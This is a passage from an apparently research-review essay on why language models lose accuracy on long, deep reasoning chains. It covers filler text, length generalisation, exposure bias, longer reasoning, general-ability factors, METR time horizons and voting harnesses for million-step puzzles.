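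Filler text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can still find the problem within it. Researchers tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B to copy out each problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, it copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was still 24% lower than on the short versions. Replacing the filler (essays by Paul Graham) with blank spaces made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

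Du and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to the filler, so it could use only the text in the short version, with a gap of 30,000 positions in the middle. Accuracy still fell from 97% to 47% on the variable sums and from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K. They link this drop to the positions that models see most often in training, so part of the damage from long inputs may itself come from unfamiliar positions.

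Shortening the input recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers had Mistral-7B copy out the relevant information, then gave it only the copy in a fresh prompt. On GSM8K problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler.

These are shallow problems, though, and larger models did much better. GPT-4o stayed at 100% on the variable sums with 30,000 spaces inserted, and lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks. (The Claude results are harder to use because the figures for two tasks are identical, which suggests a copying error.) Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's steep decline on Guo and colleagues' permutation puzzles, where the deepest solutions take only about 3,000 tokens to write.

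Blank spaces may be easier for a model to ignore than its own working, which contains many earlier rows that closely resemble the current one. Filler can also badly disrupt a simple chain, as it did with the count in Serval's ledger. Studies that compare different depths at the same input length provide better evidence.

The Prolog test of Al-Negheimish and colleagues is the cleanest of these tests. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models, first when the input grew with depth and then when it stayed at about 2,600 tokens. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

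| Depth | Input length in the original test | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, fixed input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 tokens | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Lengthening the input at depth 0 lowered the score by 13.6 points, and going from depth 0 to depth 10 at the longer length lowered it by another 17.3. Input length therefore explains a little under half of the decline in this range.

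Two features of the test could shift that share. Almost all of the program is irrelevant to a depth-0 question, while a depth-10 proof uses nearly all of it. If irrelevant rules themselves make questions harder, they mostly affect the shallow ones, and the test understates the effect of depth. But two of the four models were the Qwen3.5 models that tended to run out of tokens, so part of the apparent effect of depth may come from the output limit.

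Input length may matter more in the largest programs. At depth 22, where the typical input is 62,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of 100 provable statements, wrongly citing conditions as unsupported by the program. It correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable statements, but its reasoning mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. It seems to have answered "no" by default, either because it couldn't find the facts it needed or because it had abandoned the proof.

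*Beyond Context Length* found a similar balance on 6,550 questions about natural documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of depth within a task was associated with a drop of 1.60 points, compared with 1.66 for the same move in context length. The study did not vary depth experimentally, so these are only associations. Two AI annotators agreed on a question's depth just 65.6% of the time, and random labeling errors would normally make the effect of depth look smaller than it is.

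In software work, depth seems to matter more. *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark built from interactive web apps, grades its tasks by "restoration depth". Nine models averaged 83.4% at depth 1 and 23.1% at depth 8, a fall of 60 points, while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. The fall was still 58 points among runs whose prompts averaged 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, but 32 points among runs with prompts of 120,000 to 200,000 tokens.

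The comparison is imperfect because prompt length depends partly on what the agent did. An agent that struggles with an easy task will build up a long prompt and probably fail, which lowers the score for shallow tasks in the group with the longest prompts. That could explain why depth appears to matter less in that group.

Long inputs may also reduce accuracy indirectly, by shortening a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write shorter chains of thought for the same mathematics problem when irrelevant text comes before it. The researchers read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and found that it briefly mentioned the extra text, called it irrelevant and continued with the problem, with no sign of confusion. This shortening would presumably do the most harm on problems that need long reasoning.

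### Are deep problems just unfamiliar?

A model may also fail on long problems because it learned from short ones. Length generalisation is success on problems longer than those in training. Dziri and colleagues ran a well-known test of it in 2023, using multiplication, logic grids, and a puzzle in which the solver picks numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking any two that are adjacent.

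The researchers further trained GPT-3 on nearly every problem up to a certain size, including about 1.8 million multiplications and 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, but the model still failed on larger ones. Training on fully written-out working gave the same result. Because small networks sometimes discover a general method late, the researchers also spent $50,000 on training the model far past the point where accuracy had levelled off, but it still failed on larger problems.

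Their view that the model was matching familiar parts rests on two findings. The partial calculations behind its correct answers had appeared more often in the training data than those behind its wrong answers. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size outside the training set, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

Their argument from error types is weaker. They classified each wrong value as either a new mistake or a correct calculation from a value that was already wrong. The second kind was usually more common, which they took as a sign that models can do single steps but can't combine them. But a low, constant error rate would also produce mostly errors of the second kind, because one mistake makes every later value in a chain wrong.

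Larger problems are both deeper and less familiar, so we can't tell from these experiments which caused the failure. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) changed familiarity without adding steps. They trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

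In one experiment, every problem had two operations. The models saw three of the four possible combinations in training and scored 100% on new examples of those, but 0.01% on the fourth. They learned the fourth quickly when examples of it were added, amounting to about 0.015% of the data. Unfamiliarity therefore meets both conditions for these models, because it causes a collapse at constant depth and the collapse disappears once the combination is familiar.

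Unfamiliarity can also make shorter problems harder. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three letters as well as five, adding or dropping letters in ways that brought their working closer to the usual length. In a further experiment with one, two or three operations, models did well on the numbers of steps they had seen in training and failed on the others. Testing larger models on problems shorter than those they were trained on could therefore help tell the two explanations apart. A model trained only on fifty-step problems should find five steps easier than fifty if depth is the problem, but could also struggle with five if the problem is unfamiliar length.

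It is hard to say how far these results apply to commercial models. If a model is trained only on four-letter strings, nothing in its data shows that strings can have other lengths, whereas commercial models are trained on lists of many sizes. Zhao and colleagues report similar trends after fine-tuning Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same narrow data, but that fine-tuning may itself teach a model to handle only one length.

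Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. Under the theorem, a model's expected error on test problems is at most its training error, plus a term for sampling noise, plus 2*B* times the distance between the training and test data. *B* is the largest error possible on one problem, and the distance runs from 0 for identical data to 1 for data with no overlap. If the test problems are all longer than the training problems, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem is compatible with both total failure and perfect success.

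There is some evidence on how familiarity affects larger models. Yu and colleagues' reinforcement learning helped mainly at the depths it covered, as expected if familiarity matters. But Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning removed almost none of the decline on deep problems, which suggests unfamiliarity isn't the main cause, though they may have used too few examples.

Unfamiliar length is a good explanation for GPT-3's abrupt drop from almost perfect accuracy to failure at the edge of its training range, but a poor one for Qwen3-32B's decline in the running-sum task. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was already falling over the first 15 words, and sums of that length are very unlikely to be rare in its training data.

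### Is self-conditioning an old problem under a new name?

Researchers worried about exposure bias long before they described self-conditioning. Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it is used. During ordinary training, the model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, so the context contains none of the model's mistakes, but when the model writes, its mistakes become part of the context. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analysed this mismatch in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*.

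They borrowed a result from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert. A driver who learned only by watching someone keep perfectly to the middle of the lane would never have seen how to steer back from the verge. Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can cost. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is still on the expert's path, and each wrong step costs 1. Over *T* steps, the expected cost lies between these limits:

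*T*ε ≤ expected cost ≤ *T*²ε

The lower limit applies if a mistake has no effect on later steps. The upper one allows for a mistake that throws the learner off for the rest of the task. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the expected cost is 0.1 if errors don't feed back and up to 10 if they do. (If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it comes to about 4.9, so the upper limit is generous.)

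The chance of a run with no mistakes is 90% in either case, so exposure bias, like self-conditioning, can't explain the first mistake.

Arora and colleagues measured how error built up in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as it continued Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens. They used a version with further training on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert. They describe the growth as nearly quadratic, like that of the upper limit. But when the model always chose the most likely token, its total error was only about 60% to 70% above the lower limit, while the upper limit at that length is hundreds of times the lower one.

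Some researchers have nevertheless suspected that errors must eventually ruin any long output. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that this is a fundamental limit of next-token training. Dziri and colleagues offered a proof of a similar claim for tasks that repeat the same operation. If a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step and recovers the right value with probability at most *c*, its success rate on very long tasks can be at most about *c*/(*c* + ε).

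They assumed that *c* is tiny, because a model that has gone wrong will seldom hit the right value by luck. The ceiling is then close to zero. A model that checks its work can do much better. With ε = 1% and *c* = 9%, for example, the ceiling is 90%. The proof is therefore a good reason to expect failure from models that never correct themselves, but a much weaker reason to expect it from reasoning models that do.

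Self-conditioning is the same problem as exposure bias if "exposure bias" covers any harm that a model's own mistakes do to its later output. But the usual explanation of exposure bias is that the model continues a flawed context poorly because such contexts are unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that text full of mistakes is familiar, and that the model continues it with more mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found that new solutions resembled the failed ones in the context, which fits imitation better than unfamiliarity.

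Reinforcement learning could help whether the model is imitating its earlier mistakes or is thrown off because they are unfamiliar. It discourages imitation, and it trains the model on text it wrote itself, so its own mistakes become familiar. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the number of earlier mistakes fixed and varying how typical they are. Strange mistakes should do more harm than typical ones if unfamiliarity is the cause, and less if imitation is.

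### Does longer reasoning lead models astray?

A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to solve a problem, but also more chances to be distracted by irrelevant information. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning makes some models less accurate. To vary the length of the reasoning, they first asked for more or less thinking and set a reasoning budget. In a separate setup, they let the model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by reasoning length.

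| Task | What happened as reasoning got longer |
|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant mathematics in the prompt | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions when it chose its own length. |
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant computer code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% with set budgets, while o3 improved. |
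| A trivial question worded like a famous paradox | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got worse. |
| Predicting students' grades from their habits | Results were mixed, and Claude Opus 4 got worse with set budgets. |
| Logic grids, in which clues settle who has what | Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all got worse when they chose their own length. Set budgets gave mixed results. |

The counting questions require very little reasoning. In a typical prompt, you are told that you have an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. The models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers. In the paradox version, a prompt might describe the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then end with a question about how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve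 it. When the researchers set the budgets, models tended to do better with more distractions, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

Predicting grades doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps either. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this.

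Only the logic grids require long deduction. The researchers estimated that the largest would take about 6,400 tokens to solve without detours, well within the 16,000 allowed for reasoning. In the shortest attempts, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it often tried one possibility after another and doubted deductions it had already made. But a bad start could again cause both the long output and the failure, and the mixed results with set budgets give reason to doubt that the extra reasoning caused the failure.

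Distraction meets the first condition on the counting tasks, because it lowers accuracy even when the task has no depth. But the decline seems to depend on distracting content. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. With set budgets, o3 even improved with more reasoning on the largest logic grids, the only ones without distracting clues. The running sum and the Tower of Hanoi contain no irrelevant facts, so this kind of distraction can explain little of the failure on them. A model might still be distracted by its own abandoned ideas, but that would be closer to self-conditioning.

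### What remains when all four causes are weak?

The first few turns of the running-sum task are a useful case because none of these causes should have much effect there. The conversation is short and contains nothing irrelevant, the list of numbers is no longer than in an everyday sum, and none of the model's own mistakes are in the conversation until it makes one. Replying with only a total may be unfamiliar, but the first turn also requires this, and Qwen3-32B almost always got that turn right.

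The model's early decline therefore doesn't reduce to any of the four robustness problems, but a constant error rate would be enough to explain it without a special mechanism.

The later fall in step accuracy is harder to explain, since it appeared even when the researchers made every earlier reply correct. By turn 100 the conversation is longer and the totals are larger. To test whether these two changes are enough to cause the fall, a researcher could fill an equally long conversation with unrelated exchanges and then ask for one look-up and one addition to a three-digit total. If the model did as badly as at turn 100, the two changes would account for the whole decline. If it did better, the difference would be the part of the decline that comes from carrying a total through a hundred steps.

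## Do depth failures follow general ability?

Even if that experiment showed that carrying a total through a hundred steps causes part of Qwen3-32B's decline, better models might be better at carrying totals, as they are at most things. A model's overall score on ordinary benchmarks would then predict how many steps it can complete, and a separate depth score would add no information.

### How researchers measure general ability

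Factor analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a few underlying quantities, called factors, can account for most of the variation in the scores. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with a factor. If there is only one factor, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72, the product of their loadings.

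Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie language models' test scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They had only 29 models, and the factors overlapped. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the correlation between comprehension and reasoning as 0.51. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) instead found a strong general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores on 12 tests. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict as a sign that such studies had not met the conditions for factor analysis, such as a wide enough range of tests.

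More recent data favours a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. If those benchmarks also test a skill that varies independently of general ability, that skill can explain only part of the remaining 25%, which also includes noise.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. They then predicted a model's error on a new task with the formula

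error = *h* · σ(β · *S* + α)

where *S* is the model's list of component scores, σ is an S-shaped curve, and *h*, α and β come from fitting the formula to known results. If the new task were a depth test, the gap between the actual and predicted error would be the part that general ability can't explain.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that have taken more than one, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

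### What would a separate depth score have to show?

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two requirements for a psychological measure. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity, called divergent validity earlier, means that it agrees less with measures of different things. A depth score that ranked models in the same order as a vocabulary test would fail the second requirement.

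Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They found that benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" did not measure distinguishable things. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether held-out answers were correct, once by giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once by giving it a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a random correct answer got a higher prediction than a random wrong one. Using separate abilities improved this score by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, so the reasoning benchmarks were at least as different from each other as from the knowledge benchmarks.

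The method can detect when two abilities are really separate. Using two abilities improved the predictions by 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

This doesn't rule out a separate depth skill, because the benchmarks probably did little to test depth. All of them were single-turn, and when answers were scored by exact match, Desai and colleagues told models to reply with, for example, only a number. They also didn't subtract the general factor from the scores, which they suggest doing in future work.

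In their results, how closely two benchmarks agreed depended more on whether they shared an answer format than on whether they tested the same concept. Two depth tests that both require a bare number might agree for that reason alone. Agreement would be more convincing if the same models did well on running sums, written proofs and software projects.

A low correlation with general ability isn't enough to show that depth failures are distinct, because a very noisy test correlates weakly with everything. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) compared six measures of reasoning and found only one that was clearly separate from the rest. But the study had 28 observations from seven models, so it could have missed even a moderate correlation.

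Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a faint sign of a second dimension. The first principal component captured about half the variation, and the second was barely distinguishable from noise. The second component gave positive weights to agent benchmarks such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to a video benchmark (−0.35) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26), a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it.

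Models that were unusually good at agent tasks tended to be unusually bad at hard mathematics. This doesn't look like a depth skill, because a general ability to sustain long chains of steps should have raised scores on both. Agent tasks take many actions, and hard mathematics takes long derivations. The evidence is thin, however, because Epoch estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

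### The comparison that would settle it

The most direct test would be the sixth one described earlier, which compares models of equal general ability. A researcher could also compare models with equal single-step accuracy. No published study appears to have made either comparison for reasoning depth.

Some comparisons come close to separating reasoning depth from general ability, but none held general ability constant. Yu and colleagues matched three models on their knowledge of single facts and found very different failure rates on two-fact questions, though two steps is a short chain. The models in the running-sum study had different horizons even though they did almost equally well on the first step. On the permutation puzzles, o3-mini lasted slightly longer than o3.

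Matching models on single steps takes many trials. A model that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of 3%, which would give it a 50% horizon of 23 steps. Its error rate could also be so low that its horizon is thousands of steps. A researcher would need more than 20,000 single steps from each model to have a good chance of distinguishing a step accuracy of 99.8% from one of 99.9%.

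Matching models on general ability requires an overall score that excludes long tasks. Missing results are less of an obstacle to calculating this score than they used to be. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method that predicts any of a model's missing scores from whichever scores it has, using a table of scores that was 76.7% empty.

Counting the kinds of mistakes models make is a poor substitute for matching. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop. Weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning. Stronger ones mostly failed at common sense and at staying grounded, which includes keeping track of the situation.

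Depth failures could make up a growing share of all failures as models improve, even while becoming rarer. A weaker model can fail before it has much to keep track of, as Amazon's Nova 1 Pro did when it put a customer's loyalty tier in the field for a customer number. A larger share of depth failures therefore wouldn't show that stronger models are worse at keeping track.

### The equivalence-class study

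In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer model seems at first to do far worse at depth than an older one. Each model received a list of statements such as *a*₁ = *a*₂ and *a*₂ = *a*₃, then had to say whether two of the variables were equal. The lists were generated at random, with 2 to 144 variables in the main tests and 200 in another. The depth of a question is the smallest number of statements that connect the two variables, so asking whether *a*₁ equals *a*₃ has a depth of 2.

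With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on about 4.4% of questions at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about 0.04% at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. V3.2 is the newer model, so if it were also better overall, depth failures would seem not to follow general ability.

But V3.2 ran with its thinking mode off, while R1 always reasons before answering. The researchers also tested V3.2 with thinking on. The table shows each model's highest error rate across the different numbers of statements, on lists with 144 variables.

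| Model | Mode | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Thinking off | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Classed as non-reasoning | About 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Reasoning | About 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Thinking on | About 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reasoning | About 1.0% |

With thinking on, DeepSeek V3.2 did better than the older R1, as a general-ability account would predict. The contrast between the two models is therefore evidence about written reasoning, but almost none about whether depth improves from one generation to the next. The two modes of V3.2 aren't matched in general ability either, because thinking also raises scores on many other benchmarks.

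V3.2's 85% error rate is well above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as near-random. If a chain of statements connects two variables, they are equal, so the correct answer at every depth is "yes". V3.2 must therefore have answered "no" to most of the depth-3 questions. It may have looked for the pair in the list and answered "no" if it wasn't there. This shortcut works at depth 1 and fails at every greater depth, so it would produce a sudden drop in accuracy without any gradual loss along a chain. V3.2 also did better when the prompt presented the same problem in terms of graph connections, so part of its failure was a robustness problem in the narrow sense.

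R1's error rate rose faster with depth than it would if every step had the same chance of error. With errors this rare, a constant chance per step would make the error rate grow almost in proportion to depth, from 0.04% at depth 3 to about 0.09% at depth 7. The actual rate at depth 7 was more than eight times that prediction. Long inputs probably didn't cause the increase, since the greatest depths occur when the list has relatively few statements.

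However, search could explain the rise. To connect two distant variables, a model has to follow several possible routes. If each variable leads to two new ones, the number to check doubles with every step. With a constant chance of error per variable checked, the error rate would also roughly double with each step, which is close to the factor of about 2.1 by which R1's error rate grew. The low figures are also uncertain, because 0.04% is only four mistakes in 10,000 questions.

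### How horizons have grown

METR's time horizons give a longer view. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the researchers remarked that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. If so, that weakness has shrunk quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for successive models:

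| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 1,440-fold from first to last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had estimated that it doubled every 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because METR had few tasks that were too hard for it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the task suite as nearly saturated and gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model can do most of the longest tasks, the results set a lower bound on its horizon but no useful upper bound.

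METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and its new suite includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast and becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate.

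Progress can also look different at different success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Two models with the same horizon at one success rate could therefore have very different horizons at the other.

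### Why a moving threshold fits both accounts

If depth failures follow general ability, each new model gets further before it fails because it makes fewer mistakes of every kind. But horizons would also grow if sustaining a long task were a separate skill and developers trained each new model to be better at it, while other training raised the other benchmark scores. Newer models would have longer horizons and higher overall scores in either case.

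Epoch AI describes the same ambiguity for benchmarks in general. Scores would look much the same in what it calls the "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and the "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

A high correlation between METR's horizons and general ability proves little, because METR's models run from GPT-2 to the present, and Epoch AI points out that models released so far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a reader's notes on the paper behind Epoch's index, reports that a single benchmark typically explained 62% of the variation in horizons and that the combined index predicted them better.

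Controlling for release date would make the comparison fairer. It would show whether models that are unusually good for their age also have unusually long horizons. If general ability and the logarithm of the horizon each had a correlation of 0.95 with release date and 0.93 with each other, their correlation among models of the same age would be only 0.28.

Uneven progress gives some support to the idea of separate skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but remained weaker on work that required judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI have grown much more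 slowly than METR's trend suggests. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so horizons may have grown fastest on the kinds of task used in training. But messy work is hard for reasons other than depth, so the uneven progress is better evidence against a single ability than for a separate depth skill.

Training experiments like the one by Yu and colleagues, but with longer chains, could distinguish between the accounts more directly. A researcher could train a model on long running sums, then test it on long proofs and on short questions about science and history. If only the proofs improved, depth would look like a separate skill. If the short questions improved as much, the training would have raised something more general. If neither improved, the model would have learned only to add long lists of numbers.

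## What does it show when outside help removes the failure?

Training changes the model, so success after training doesn't show what the model could do before. A researcher can instead keep the model fixed and change the help it gets. Suppose a model always loses track of a fifty-word running sum. The researcher writes a program that gives it one addition at a time and stores the total between calls, and the model then gets the right answer. The program did none of the addition, so the model must already have been able to add.

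According to the argument from repair, if help that adds no knowledge of the steps restores success, the model didn't lack that knowledge. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show what the model did lack, because the help may have supplied planning, memory or checking. In the example, the program stored the total, so the model and program together can keep a running total, but the model alone still can't. Solvers for permutation puzzles and code interpreters in the Apple dispute are even weaker evidence, because they also carried out steps.

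*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, but that nobody has a reliable way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. It lists this as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. When outside help fixes a particular failure, though, we can list what the help supplied and see what the model still had to do.

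### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it without a single wrong move using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't a reasoning model. Their system makes a separate call to the model for every move:

1. A program writes a prompt containing the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs.
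2. The model replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
3. The program throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and asks again.
4. It keeps collecting replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It copies the winning position into the next prompt.

Under this strategy, the model moves the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disc. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. It needs to know only the position and the last move. Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying a strategy didn't help, but theirs was a recursive algorithm, which requires the solver to keep track of its place in a series of nested smaller puzzles. Their finding is therefore compatible with this result.

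The format check also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 discs exactly once, so the designers supplied some of the checking as well as the plan, the division into steps and the memory. The model had to apply a rule to a position and write out the new one. Meyerson and colleagues say they chose this design to separate execution from the ability to work out a strategy.

When several models were also tested on isolated moves, their error rate barely changed as discs were added. Bigger positions in this puzzle therefore aren't noticeably harder to handle one at a time. If a model fails when it writes the whole solution in one reply, the cause is probably something about doing the moves together, such as the growing context.

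### Why voting works, and when it stops working

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a program takes the majority of three independent votes. The majority is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

This small improvement raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from about 0.004% to 74%.

The voting rule in the million-step study is stronger. If *p* is the chance that a vote is right, *k* is the required lead, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

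1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three, voting gives the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes per step stays manageable.

All of this assumes that the voters' errors are independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models the alternative with a shared-failure state, an occasional condition that changes every voter's error rate at once. Suppose that all the voters make the same mistake on 0.1% of steps, and on the rest each voter errs independently about 0.9% of the time. Each voter is still right 99% of the time, but a majority of three now completes 1,000 steps only 29% of the time, and no number of extra votes could raise this above 37%. *State-dependent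 error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves more generally that adding voters drives the error to zero if their errors are independent but leaves a fixed amount of error if they are correlated.

In the worst case, the 1% error rate comes from ten steps in every thousand that the model always gets wrong. Its average step accuracy is 99%, but it will never finish the task, however many votes the program takes. On a step that the model gets right 40% of the time, taking a majority of three votes lowers accuracy to 35%.

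Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. But that sample covers less than 1% of the puzzle, so it could easily have missed a few hard moves. In the full run, move 10,241 needed 18 votes before the correct move won. In the published wrong replies, the model mistook disc 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disc and moved disc 13 onto it. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the system counted these as separate answers, which split the wrong votes.

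### A few steps cause most of the failures

In Checker Jumping, shared errors are much more damaging. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave reasoning models a strategy for the puzzle and compared three ways of carrying it out. The model wrote the whole solution in one reply, restarted from wherever its last reply stopped, or made each move in a separate call. Separate calls generally worked best, though GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

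To locate the errors, every step was sampled 50 times, or 25 for the Tower of Hanoi. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step in puzzles with up to 12 discs. On Checker Jumping, most steps almost never went wrong, but in larger puzzles a few went wrong more than half the time.

Voting can't correct a step if most votes give the same wrong answer. Separate calls also make the mistake permanent. If one reply leaves out a checker, the next call starts from a board without it and has no record of the earlier board. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

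Their results for GPT-5.2 show how little the number of moves can matter:

| Checkers a side | Moves | Separate calls | Separate calls with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always completed 288 moves but never completed 255. An error rate that depends only on the number of steps, whether constant or rising, can't produce that pattern.

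The errors on the hard steps are mostly copying errors, where the model picks the right move but miswrites the new board. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue ones. Larger puzzles have longer rows, so copying gets harder as the number of moves grows. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each checker its own number, but haven't tested this. If it worked, the failure would be a robustness problem in the narrow sense, because the puzzle would be unchanged.

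A program that counted the checkers, as Meyerson's program counts the discs, would catch these errors too. The voting method in the table had no such check, so separate calls and voting together can probably achieve more than the results show.

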